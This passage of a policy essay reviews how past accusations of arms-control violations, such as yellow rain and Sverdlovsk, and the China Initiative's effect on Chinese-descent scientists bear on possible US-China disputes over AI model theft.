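*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, is the clearest study of what followed. It used the addresses on scientific papers to identify scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and then left. About 900 left in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021, and departures rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began. About two thirds of those who left in the later period went to China. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese American researchers, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving.

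The initiative can't explain all of this. Departures had been rising since 2010, Chinese universities were offering better pay and laboratories, and the pandemic and new visa rules arrived in the same years. The people who answered the survey may also have been more worried than those who didn't. A study by Robert Flynn and colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter American doctoral programs between 2016 and 2019, a change that began before the initiative did. The prosecutions probably added to a trend that had already begun. The United States bore some of the loss, because scientists who left took their skills with them, often to China, which Washington was trying to keep from acquiring those skills.

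### Did the charges do the damage?

| Public charge | Later evidence | Time to settle it | What became of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Almost certainly false | About 3 years to the bee explanation | Still in force |
| Sverdlovsk, 1980 | True | 12 years | Still in force |
| Soviet tests over 150 kilotons, 1984 | Probably false | About 4 years | Took effect in 1990 with better verification |
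| Kara Sea, 1997 | False | Under 3 months | US Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 and 2018 | Disputed in 2015, stronger by 2018 | Never tested in court | Lost force, never renounced |

None of the three false or probably false charges in the table ended an agreement. The 2015 commitment fared worst, but in that case the accusers were probably right by 2018.

Disputes over compliance often followed the general state of relations. Haig spoke less than two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when arms control had already stalled. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* argued in 1985 that changes in other areas of politics were far more likely to affect attitudes to verification than the reverse. On that view, an accusation is mostly a symptom of distrust, and later events fit. Another SIPRI chapter had warned that the Reagan administration's charges had damaged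 the credibility of arms control in a way that might be hard to repair. Yet in 1987, although the administration had not withdrawn its charges, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and placed inspectors in each other's countries.

But a charge that results from bad relations can still make things worse. Governments that doubted the yellow rain charge kept quiet because they feared its effects, and the dispute over yields gave opponents of a test ban an argument for years. Relations and the scientific evidence both improved in the late 1980s, so it is hard to say which did more to end the dispute over yields.

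Doubtful charges did the most damage when the accuser followed them with force. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, saying that it made a nerve gas ingredient for Osama bin Laden. Tucker points out that the public evidence was one secretly collected soil sample, which no neutral laboratory had checked. The strike destroyed the factory, and the owner sued. The mistaken belief that Iraq was still hiding weapons of mass destruction had far worse consequences when the United States invaded in 2003. Following an accusation of AI model theft with export controls is a stronger response than a speech like the one in Berlin, but a weaker one than a missile strike or an invasion.

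This sample is small and unrepresentative. Even if the three false charges were a random sample of all such charges, the survival of all three agreements would be compatible with a collapse rate as high as 63%. But these charges are famous, American and unusually well documented, and four of the five charges in the table concern nuclear or biological weapons, which gave both sides strong reasons to keep talking. Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk also concern the same convention, which has many members, so one quarrel was unlikely to end it. A pledge between two governments about commercial secrets would have weaker protection against collapse.

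Other selections of cases lean the other way. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four cases in which nobody now disputes the violation, from Germany's rearmament after the First World War to North Korea's nuclear program. They admit that critics might call the sample skewed. Only one case ended peacefully with the violation corrected, when the Soviet Union gave up an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk after more than six years of American pressure. A reader of that study would worry mostly about accusing too late, rather than too early as the history of yellow rain would suggest.

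Some cases are missing from both lists. Historians still count a false charge as true if it was never exposed, and nobody made a charge about a violation that went unnoticed. If two governments distrusted each other's accusations so much that they never signed an agreement, there was nothing to survive or collapse. The United States and China are in that position on AI model theft today.
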